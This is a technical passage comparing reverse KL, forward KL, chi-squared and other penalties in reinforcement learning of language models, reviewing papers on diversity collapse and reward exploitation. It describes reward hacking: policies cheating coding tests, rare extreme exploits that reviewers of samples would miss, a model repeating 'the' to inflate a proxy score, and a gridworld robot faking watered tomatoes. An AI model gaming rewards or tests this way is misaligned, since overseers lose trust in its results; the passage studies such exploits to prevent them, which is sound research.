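Most experiments comparing reverse and forward KL use checkable rewards, where a program gives 1 to an accepted answer and 0 to any other. As the previous section showed, answers with equal scores keep their reference odds under both KLs. The two directions therefore produce the same family of best policies, and any two of these policies with the same success rate on a prompt are identical on that prompt.

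The direction affects only which success rate a given β produces. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* derives both rates in closed form; to give its full title, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the reference succeeds with probability q, the best policies succeed with probabilities

$$Z_{\text{forward}}=\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2},\qquad Z_{\text{reverse}}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-q}{q}\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

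If the reference is right half the time and β is 0.1 for both penalties, the forward-KL policy is right 95.2% of the time and the reverse-KL policy 99.995%. Raising the reverse-KL coefficient to about 0.33 gives exactly the forward-KL policy, but the coefficient that matches depends on the prompt. If the reference is right only 10% of the time, forward KL at 0.1 reaches 91%, while reverse KL at 0.33 reaches 69%.

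Both rates are always higher than q. Pass@k, a common measure of variety, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the penalised optimum succeeds more often than the reference on every training prompt, its pass@k on those prompts must also be higher for every k. So when pass@k falls below the starting model's, either training failed to reach the optimum, the policy could not represent it, or the drop occurred on prompts outside the training set.

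The same reasoning applies to the experiment with 1s and 2s. The best policy would have kept the reference's odds between the two digits. Unless those odds were already extreme, a run that produced only one digit had lost more variety than its objective required.

### When the policy cannot represent the target

The textbook effect returns if the policy is too restricted to match its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) argues that this is usually true of language models. At small β, the reverse-KL target is close to the strict filter described in the previous section, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Earlier proofs show that for some models and quite simple checks, no model that writes one token at a time can reproduce the filtered model. To do so, the policy would have to coordinate its choices at every token so that every accepted answer keeps its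 share of the probability, which is much harder than memorising a single accepted answer.

At small β, the reverse KL penalty does little to discourage a policy from always writing the same correct answer. Suppose the reference spreads its correct answers evenly over 20,000 strings. A policy that always writes one of them has a reverse KL about log 20,000, or 9.9, higher than a policy that keeps them all. At β = 0.001, this increases the penalty by only 0.0099 in units of reward. If the policy cannot keep all 20,000 without making mistakes, it does better by writing one string whenever this raises its accuracy by at least one percentage point.

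Dymetman demonstrates the effect on a problem small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, and the reference produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The policy chooses its third token based only on the second, without access to the first, so its most reliable way to succeed is to repeat one token throughout.

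| 1/β | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 10 | 000 in 97% |
| 100 | 000 in 99.6% |

The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences that this policy drops. Dymetman also computed the restricted policy with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model. It covers far more of the valid sequences, but only about 39% of its outputs are valid, hardly better than the reference. Both labels fit the policies in this example.

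That second policy minimises a forward KL from the filtered model, whereas a forward-KL anchoring penalty measures distance from the reference. Dymetman cites experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues, including Dymetman, in which moving the fitting divergence towards forward KL improved diversity but reduced precision somewhat. Those experiments support changing the training objective more directly than they support changing the penalty.

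A forward-KL penalty does discourage a policy from abandoning answers more strongly than a reverse-KL penalty. Suppose a policy cuts the answers that made up half of the reference's probability to a millionth of their former share. Its reverse KL is then 0.69, and abandoning them altogether would add almost nothing. Its forward KL is 6.6 and would grow without limit as their share approached zero. But at β = 0.001, these penalties reduce the reward by only 0.0007 and 0.0066. Even under forward KL, one extra percentage point of accuracy would outweigh the penalty for this cut.

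Optimization can also cause collapse, even when the policy is not restricted. When Dymetman let the third token depend on both earlier ones, so that the policy could represent the filtered model, training at small β still collapsed. The early gradient pushed the policy towards a single valid sequence before it could get near the target. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, and we cannot infer from the toy model how severe the restriction is for a large language model.

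### Trials with checkable rewards

The main experimental evidence for the labels comes from Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*. They sampled eight answers per question from the starting model. On questions it already answered reliably (at least six of eight correct for Llama, seven for Qwen), they dropped the reward and trained only with a penalty for diverging from the starting model. On the harder questions they used the reward with no penalty. For the penalty, they tried forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded f-divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

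They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries using the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, on a second SQL benchmark, Spider, and on mathematics. In separate runs, they trained Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. The mathematics figures below are averages of pass@k over several tests, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training and test | Starting model | GRPO, no KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
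|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: SQL, tested on Bird (pass@16) | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 72.4 |
| Llama: SQL, tested on Spider (pass@16) | 93.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama: SQL, tested on mathematics | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama: mathematics, tested on mathematics | 55.1 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen: mathematics, tested on mathematics | 65.4 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

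On Bird, the direction of the KL penalty made no difference. Forward KL had its largest advantage on mathematics after SQL training, where the reverse-KL policy did worse than one trained with no penalty. That advantage seems to come more from protection against forgetting than from a wider range of answers to familiar questions. Reverse KL does not always reduce pass@k, since on Qwen it improved on the starting model.

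Li and colleagues also tested variety more directly. They built a model that wrote SQL in several styles, trained it further, and looked at 32 samples per question. The model settled on one style with reverse KL but kept several with forward KL.

These comparisons change more than the direction of the KL. Li and colleagues kept a familiar question only if another sampled answer to it was correct, and they computed the penalty on that answer. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers. The reverse-KL baseline did not use this scheme. The α-divergences, which lie between the two KLs, allow a cleaner comparison. As the setting moved towards forward KL, pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1 to 82.5 to 83.6, and reached 85.7 with forward KL. Scores on Bird rose in the same order, from 69.1 to 71.6. But the reverse-KL baseline scored 71.8 on Bird, well above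 the α-divergence closest to reverse KL, so where and how a penalty is applied probably matters as well as its direction.

An August 2026 experiment separates the two better. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics and then on general chat, varying only the second-stage penalty between runs. It scored retention on a scale where 100 means the model kept all its mathematical accuracy and 0 means it forgot as much as a model trained with no penalty.

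| Mathematics kept after chat training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all answers | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| Reverse KL, correct answers only | 48 | 5 | 4 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 74 | 73 | 43 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

Forward KL retained more at every model size. The −340 may be inflated if the unpenalised model forgot little, because the scale divides by the amount that model forgot. Forward KL's advantage was less consistent in chat, where it scored higher on two models but reverse KL scored higher on the 1.7B model. Reward models produced the chat scores, so they cannot be used to tell whether the policies were exploiting the reward.

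The last row is the method that the paper proposes, correctness-conditioned KL. It starts by splitting the forward KL into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\text{success rates})+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^+)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^-)$$

π⁺ is the policy restricted to correct answers, and π⁻ is the policy restricted to wrong ones. The first part penalizes the policy for becoming more accurate than the reference, and the third penalizes it for distributing its wrong answers differently from the reference. CoKL keeps only the second part, which compares the policy's correct answers with the reference's. If the policy can represent any distribution, the best policy under CoKL is always right and has the reference's mix of correct answers, which makes it the same as the filtered model.

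CoKL raises the probability of stored correct answers from the reference and subtracts a correction based on the policy's current correct answers. On the 1.7B model, removing the correction lowered the mathematics score only from 75 to 73, while removing the stored answers lowered it to 4. This suggests that forward KL protects old skills because its samples come from the reference, so training keeps showing the policy answers that it has stopped giving. A reverse-KL penalty uses the policy's own samples, so an answer that no longer appears among them has no direct effect on the gradient.

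Other results favour neither direction. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied long training runs in which accuracy rose and then abruptly dropped. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training updates strengthen or weaken together, and they found that strategies roughly matched different methods of solving a problem. They prove that neither a KL nor a Jensen–Shannon penalty of fixed strength β can prevent the policy from concentrating on one strategy once the reward gap between the best two strategies is large enough relative to β.

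Methods can differ in expected reward even though all correct answers score 1, because a policy may be able to choose a method without knowing which attempts will succeed. Each method is then worth its success rate. Suppose two methods are equally common under the reference. By the formulas in the previous section, the better one takes 99% of the probability once its reward is higher by 4.6β under reverse KL, or by 49.5β under forward KL. At β = 0.001, these are gaps of about 0.5 and 5 percentage points in success rate. Under either penalty, a large enough gap concentrates the policy on the better method, but at the same coefficient forward KL requires a much larger gap.

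Huang and colleagues added either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty to GRPO and tested both versions on two Qwen models and four benchmarks. KL scored higher in five of the eight comparisons and Jensen–Shannon in three. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 43.3% with KL and 40.0% with Jensen–Shannon, a difference of one question. Runs with either penalty could still collapse late in training. Their own method prompts the model with four different strategies per question and penalises any strategy whose correct answers gain probability faster than those of the others. It reached 56.7% on the same test. Its penalty is also a KL divergence, but it compares the four strategies rather than the whole range of possible outputs.

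Some of the damage blamed on reverse KL may come from how programs compute it. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept reverse KL but restored the term for later tokens that the usual per-token penalty omits. In their main large-model trial on mathematics, pass@16 rose, and the policy kept more entropy and drifted less than with the usual penalty. Some popular code also penalises forward KL by accident, so a run described as "GRPO with KL" may not be a clean test of either direction.

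The trials partly support the labels. Forward KL usually preserves more of what the starting model could do, especially outside the new training data. There is weaker evidence that it preserves more variety on the training task, and the theory gives no reason to expect that it would once the policy reaches its optimum.

### From lost variety to exploits

None of these trials sorted exploits by kind, and most used checkers that accept few wrong answers. Concentrating on accepted answers made the policies' answers less varied but usually no less correct. With a flawed checker, the same concentration could lead a policy to constantly use an exploit it had used only occasionally.

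Suppose a model solves a coding task honestly in 2% of attempts and tricks the tests in another 1%. If training raises the pass rate to 90%, the best policy under either forward or reverse KL is honest 60% of the time and cheats 30% of the time, because accepted answers keep their odds relative to one another. A policy that collapses onto one accepted program passes just as often, but its passes are either all honest or all cheating. The labels offer some guidance on how likely such a collapse is, but they don't predict which program the policy would collapse onto.

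In Dymetman's toy model, the policy settled on the sequences it could most reliably get right, which were the repetitive ones. Similarly, a trick that passes every test in the same way may be easier to repeat than an honest solution that has to change with each task. If so, a restricted policy would tend to collapse onto the trick even if the reference used it less often than honest solutions. None of these trials tested this.

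Training on stored answers could also have the opposite effect. If the starting model rarely cheats, most of its accepted answers are honest, and a forward-KL penalty computed on them helps the policy retain honest solutions. But the scheme that Li and colleagues used applies this penalty only to questions the model can already answer. It applies no penalty to the hard questions, where honest success is rare and a trick would gain the most reward.

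## Which penalties make a rare, high-scoring output expensive?

If the reference almost never produces an exploit, the best policy will produce it noticeably often only when the extra reward outweighs the extra penalty. Under chi-squared, that penalty grows in proportion to the exploit's rarity. Under reverse KL it grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, and under forward KL and squared Hellinger it hardly changes. The choice of divergence therefore determines how large the reward's errors on rare outputs can be before the penalty stops limiting the damage.

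### The charge for a rare exploit

Suppose the reference produces an exploit with probability q and the trained policy produces it with probability ε. The cheapest way to do this under any f-divergence is to scale down all other outputs equally. That leaves only two density ratios, and the divergence becomes

$$D_f=q\,f\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{q}\right)+(1-q)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-q}\right)$$

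The table gives the approximate charge for small q, and then its value when the policy uses the exploit in 1% of its outputs.

| Penalty | Charge for small q | q = 10⁻³ | q = 10⁻⁶ | q = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | ε²/q | 0.08 | 100 | 10⁸ |
| Reverse KL | ε log(ε/q) − ε | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Forward KL | ε | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared Hellinger | ε | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

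Making the exploit a million times rarer under the reference policy multiplies the chi-squared penalty by a million but adds only about 0.14 to the reverse-KL penalty. Almost all of the forward-KL penalty comes from the probability that other outputs lose, so it barely depends on which outputs gain that probability. The squared Hellinger penalty comes mainly from the exploit, through the term (√ε − √q)², but this term only approaches ε as the exploit gets rarer.

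Suppose the exploit scores one point more than every other output and β is 0.1. If q falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the exploit's share of the best policy's outputs falls from 2.2% to about two in a hundred million under reverse KL. Under chi-squared, the share is about six times q in both cases. Under forward KL it stays at 90%, and under squared Hellinger at 99%. When the exploit's lead in reward, G, exceeds β and q is very small, these last two shares are about 1 − β/G and 1 − (β/G)², so rarity gives no protection under either penalty.

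Chi-squared penalizes rare good answers as heavily as rare exploits. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of about one third, the whole answer has a probability of around 10⁻⁹⁵, and a chi-squared penalty on whole outputs practically forbids the policy from giving that exact answer 1% of the time. The policy can still move probability towards a large group of answers if the reference fairly often produces one of them. Chi-squared therefore suits a reference that can already do the task reasonably well, but it makes it hard for the policy to learn something the reference hardly ever does.

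A Wasserstein penalty is roughly ε times the distance between the exploit and the outputs it replaces. The exploit's rarity doesn't affect the penalty, which is large only if the exploit is unlike normal outputs.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The calculation so far holds the exploit's score fixed. If rarer outputs can have higher scores, the outcome depends on whether the score or the charge grows faster. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked this out for reverse KL. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly very high values become rare under the reference. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

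$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\Pr(R>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0$$

Financial returns are a familiar example. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

Their theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite mean, some policy reaches any average proxy reward you name while its reverse KL stays below any limit you name. The proof constructs the policy:

1. Pick a high threshold t, and let q(t) be the chance that an output of the reference scores above it.
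2. Raise the total probability of those outputs to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down the rest.
3. Each of those outputs scores more than t, so together they raise the average by about c or more.
4. The reverse KL is at most about (c/t) log(1/q(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the reverse KL shrinks to zero as t rises.

The constant c can be as large as we like. The construction also applies to language models because generating a token only appends it to the text, and the score depends only on the finished text.

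If the true reward is light-tailed, the same tiny KL keeps the true reward close to its value under the reference policy. In the limit, the proxy reward grows without bound while the true reward ends up no higher than where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the proxy reward follows a power law, with a t⁻³ chance of scoring above t, and the policy moves just enough probability onto outputs scoring t to raise its average proxy reward by 1,000 points.

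| Score t | Reference probability q | Share ε | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 2.4 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 0.034 | 10¹² |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 10¹⁵ |

Of the exploits that earn the 1,000 points, the rarest and most extreme incurs the smallest penalty under reverse KL and the largest under chi-squared. The choice of penalty therefore affects the form of exploitation here. Reverse KL favours an exploit that appears once in a million outputs with an enormous score, which somebody reading a few hundred samples would almost certainly miss.

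The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the proxy reward and the KL are more likely to grow together. They worry more about training that caps the KL or adjusts β to hit a target. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. With the KL capped, they argue, it would get more reward by making its exploits more extreme, and would give up quality to do so.

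Kwa and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm), adjusting β towards a KL target. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward, and the proxy reward added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still readable but used "the" more than usual. Later, completions contained "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this. They did not repeat the run with another divergence.

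The problem extends beyond KL penalties. In simulations, Kwa and colleagues drew up to 65,536 samples and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With normally distributed errors, the true reward rose steadily as the number of samples grew. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, it peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then fell. With the heaviest tail, it never rose noticeably above zero.

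### What Kwa and colleagues measured in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. So did the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

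A sample of 16,000 texts will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring string had a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the reverse KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so even a reverse KL penalty would discourage an exploit like that.

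The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it cannot rule out a higher-scoring one. Because a model with a limited context length has a highest possible score, its rewards are never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, it matters whether the rewards follow a heavy-tailed curve up to scores high enough to make the exploit worthwhile.

Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee safety either. If the error is independent of the true reward, the exponential tilt splits into two factors, exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β), and training raises the true reward just as it would without any error. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent, and they give an example in which dependence limits the gain. The true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 for outputs whose true reward is within one point of the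 average, and is zero for all others. Extremely high proxy scores come almost entirely from the outputs near the average, so stronger selection cannot raise the true reward by more than about a point. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even though reward models appear to have light tails.

### The tail condition for each penalty

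For chi-squared, a short argument limits what any exploit can gain. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference. Because t − 1 averages to zero under the reference, subtracting μ from the reward changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(t-1)(R-\mu)\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(t-1)^2\big]}\;\sigma=\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

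The only requirement is a finite σ. In the power-law example, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can move at most 10⁻⁹ of its probability onto outputs scoring 10⁶, which earns it 0.001 points instead of 1,000. If the tail fell as t^(−1.5), the variance would be infinite and chi-squared would fail too.

The inequality holds for any function of the output, including the error. The gain in true reward is therefore at least the gain in proxy reward minus the error's standard deviation times √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues base their guarantee for correlated proxies on the same inequality. It also applies to the true reward, so a limit on chi-squared that protects against error restricts real improvement in the same way.

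Reverse KL needs a stronger condition. The identity used to derive the exponential tilt implies that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big]$$

for every positive β. The right side is finite only if the average of exp(R/β) is, so the upper tail must fall at least exponentially. If the tail falls like exp(−x/s), the average is finite only when β is greater than s. At a smaller β, the penalised objective has no maximum. With a heavy tail there is no maximum at any β.

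Forward KL and squared Hellinger limit the gain from rare, high-scoring outputs only if the reward is bounded. Moving a share ε of the probability onto an output adds about ε to the penalty, however rare the output is. If scores have no upper limit, neither does the reward gained for that penalty. This happens even when scores are normally distributed.

| Penalty | What the reward must satisfy under the reference | Largest gain at divergence D |
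|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Finite standard deviation σ | σ√D |
| Reverse KL | Upper tail falls at least exponentially | σ√(2D) if scores are normal |
| Squared Hellinger | Highest and lowest scores differ by at most B | B√D |
| Forward KL | Highest and lowest scores differ by at most B | B√(D/2) |

These limits do not rank the penalties, because each D is on its own scale; a policy's chi-squared divergence, for example, is usually much larger than its reverse KL. Comparing σ with B is more useful. The standard deviation σ describes the scores that the reference's outputs usually get, and developers can estimate it by sampling. B depends on the most overrated of all possible strings, which sampling will not find. Developers who use forward KL or Hellinger can set B themselves by clipping the reward, although Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping distorts a reward whose real values are heavy-tailed,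 such as trading profits.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) turns this property of chi-squared into a training method. The method starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a reverse-KL penalty, the best policy satisfies R = β log t plus a constant, so a policy's density ratios imply a reward for every answer. DPO adjusts the policy until those rewards predict which answer people preferred.

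Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces log t with t + log t, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty (defined with a factor of ½) to the reverse-KL one. The KL term is included because chi-squared alone can cut an answer's probability to zero, and the reward can then no longer be recovered from the ratio. Even a small KL weight avoids this without weakening their guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, the density ratio t can reach at most about 21 under χPO, up to a constant factor. Under reverse KL alone, it can reach about 485 million.

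The guarantee concerns coverage, meaning how well the reference's outputs represent those of another policy. Huang and colleagues measure it by the average density ratio under that policy, C, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence as defined in this report. If a reward model learned from the reference's outputs has a typical error e on them, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument its average error on the other policy's outputs is at most about e√C. As the policy drifts from the reference, this bound grows with √C while the penalty grows with βC, so the error can exceed the penalty by at most e²/(4β). Reverse KL gives no such bound, because a policy can have a small KL and a large C.

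With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, χPO falls short of any given policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the coverage of that policy alone. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The constant in the χPO bound grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. They also assume that each answer has a numerical reward and that the difference between two answers' rewards determines the odds of preferring one to the other. They prove that no algorithm can have this kind of guarantee if preferences need not fit this pattern.

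The χPO paper illustrates its theoretical guarantee with an example. One safe answer makes up half of the reference's outputs and has a reward of ½. Two rare answers have probability 1/(2n) each, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. Everything else is worth 0. There is a reasonable chance that none of the n comparisons includes either rare answer, and training may then rank the worthless one above the valuable one. Suppose it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. By the paper's formulas, the DPO policy produces the worthless rare answer 96% of the time, so its true reward is far below the reference's. The χPO policy produces that answer 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99.5%.

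Part of that gap comes from using the same β. At its best β, about 0.145, the DPO policy gives the safe answer 94% of the time, so careful tuning recovers most of the loss. χPO's advantage grows with more data. In a two-prompt version of the example, the loss under reverse KL shrinks no faster than 1/log n at any β, compared with 1/√n for χPO.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters. The figures are win rates in per cent against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

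| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO tolerates a small β and long training far better than DPO does. At the standard setting in the first row, which is also the best for each method, the difference is within the noise. χPO adds a second penalty on top of the first, so at equal β its policy also stays closer to the reference. The results are good evidence that χPO is harder to mistune, and weak evidence that it reaches a better policy.

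The runs also test chi-squared imperfectly, because Huang and colleagues clipped the density ratios and in some runs raised them to a power of ¼ to keep training stable. Their list of settings suggests that only the two-pass runs at β = 0.05 used the full chi-squared term. For an exploit with q = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, the ¼-power penalty is about 0.07, close to the 0.08 under reverse KL and far below the 50 under their version of chi-squared. It exceeds the reverse KL penalty only for much rarer exploits.

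The win rates don't show which exploits either method removed. Huang and colleagues generated the summaries by always taking the most likely next token, so an exploit used in 1% of samples would probably not have appeared. The guarantee covers mistakes that come from having too little data about rare outputs, but it doesn't cover errors that people make when they compare answers. If labellers reliably prefer flattery, flattery has a high "true" reward in this theory, and the chatbot example showed that chi-squared can favour a common exploit like this.

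Developers can apply the same idea without training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a method that samples answers from the reference policy and accepts them with probabilities proportional to max{0, R − λ}. This rule, which is zero up to a cut-off λ and rises linearly with reward above it, is optimal under the chi-squared penalty. The paper's guarantee for best-of-n sampling depends on the largest density ratio of the policy that best-of-n is compared with, which is usually far above the average ratio.

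Both analyses judge a reward model by its squared error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that this measure is artificial for best-of-n sampling, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer is selected. It also questions whether a true numerical reward exists when people only compare answers.

### Sensitivity to errors in the reward

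The effect of a small reward error depends on how steeply the density ratio rises with the reward when λ is held fixed, which a worst-case bound doesn't show. Suppose an output is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and the reward model overrates it by a further 0.001β. The ratio then rises by 0.0005 under chi-squared, 0.1 under reverse KL, about 2 under squared Hellinger and about 11 under forward KL.

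One of Wu and colleagues' algorithms uses this slope to choose which answers people should compare, favouring those whose probability would change most if the estimated reward were wrong.

The constant in these bounds is 1 for reverse KL, at least 1 for forward KL, and below 1 for chi-squared mixed with reverse KL. For that mixture, the constant comes from the quantity 1/(1 + 2t), where t is the density ratio, so the quantity is smaller for outputs that have already gained probability. The constant is also below 1 for the sum of the two KLs, where the quantity is t/(1 + t), so adding a reverse-KL term removes the weakness of forward KL in these bounds. Pure chi-squared doesn't meet the conditions for the bounds because of its cut-off at zero.

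*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) covers training on a fixed set of comparisons. With a KL penalty, the number of comparisons needed to come close to the best penalised score grows in proportion to the coverage ratio. If f″ stays above a positive constant, as it does for chi-squared, the number does not depend on coverage. This is because, under chi-squared, an error δ in the reward changes an output's probability by at most about qδ/(2β), so an output that the data missed because it is rare can gain only a little probability.

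So far, only small simulations support the theory for online training. Wu and colleagues used ten possible actions and found that policies trained with either mixed penalty came closer to the optimum than policies trained with reverse KL. But they measured each policy against the best score under its own penalty, so the result doesn't show that the mixed penalties gave a higher true reward. Their analysis also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails.

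## Does a chi-squared penalty stop exploits that a KL penalty lets through?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in five settings where training without a penalty leads to reward exploitation. With a well-chosen coefficient, both penalties prevented most of the damage. In the language-model trial, chi-squared worked over a wider range of coefficients and its results varied less between runs, but it usually achieved only slightly higher true reward. In tasks with many steps, the choice between chi-squared and KL mattered less than whether the penalty compared the policies' actions or the situations those actions led to.

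### A guarantee for correlated proxies

The experiments follow from a theorem that sets a minimum for the gain in true reward. Measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Write ρ for the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the situations and actions that the reference visits. (Laidlaw and colleagues call it r, but that letter already stands for the true reward here.) Then

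$$G_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

where μ is the occupancy measure. The theorem covers any policy that avoids the situations and actions the reference never reaches.

The proof splits the standardised proxy into ρ times the true reward and a leftover with variance 1 − ρ². A policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the leftover's mean by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument in the previous section. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

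Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the policy's chi-squared divergence is 1. The leftover can then account for up to 0.8 standard deviations of proxy gain. If the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.17. If the proxy rises by only 0.7, the theorem allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.17.

The factor 1/ρ makes it look as though a weaker correlation gives a better guarantee, but the opposite is true. The proxy gain itself cannot exceed √χ², so the guaranteed gain is at most

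$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

At a chi-squared divergence of 1, this is 0.05 standard deviations for ρ = 0.1, 0.33 for ρ = 0.6 and 0.63 for ρ = 0.9.

Maximising the guaranteed gain means maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). Because of the square root, this penalty grows in proportion to the size of a small departure from the reference policy, whereas an ordinary chi-squared penalty grows with its square. The policy therefore stays at the reference unless moving away raises the proxy reward faster than the penalty.

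Designers can estimate the proxy's standard deviation by running the reference policy, but they usually can't compute the correlation ρ because they can't measure the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried a range of coefficients. In traffic, glucose control and the gridworld, the best coefficient for the theorem's penalty was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. The theorem gives a coefficient that small only if ρ is about 0.98. Unless the correlations were that high, the guarantee didn't cover the best runs.

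For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the theorem's guaranteed gain never rises above zero, and another in which maximising the guaranteed gain leads to the best possible policy. Whether the theorem is useful for a particular task therefore has to be tested empirically.

### Five proxies and their exploits

| Setting | Proxy reward | Exploit |
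|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed of all cars | A controlled car stops on the on-ramp, so motorway traffic speeds along while the cars behind it wait indefinitely |
| Pandemic | A score that omits the political cost of some decisions | The policy can choose politically costly lockdown levels for free |
| Glucose | A score that puts weight on the price of insulin | The policy gives too little insulin |
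| Language model | A small reward model's score | The policy writes nonsense that scores well |
| Gridworld | Number of tomatoes that appear watered | A robot stands in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looks watered |

The traffic reference imitates a standard model of human driving, and the glucose reference imitates a hand-tuned controller. The pandemic reference imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used against COVID-19. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the gridworld reference on the true reward, then made it act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement.

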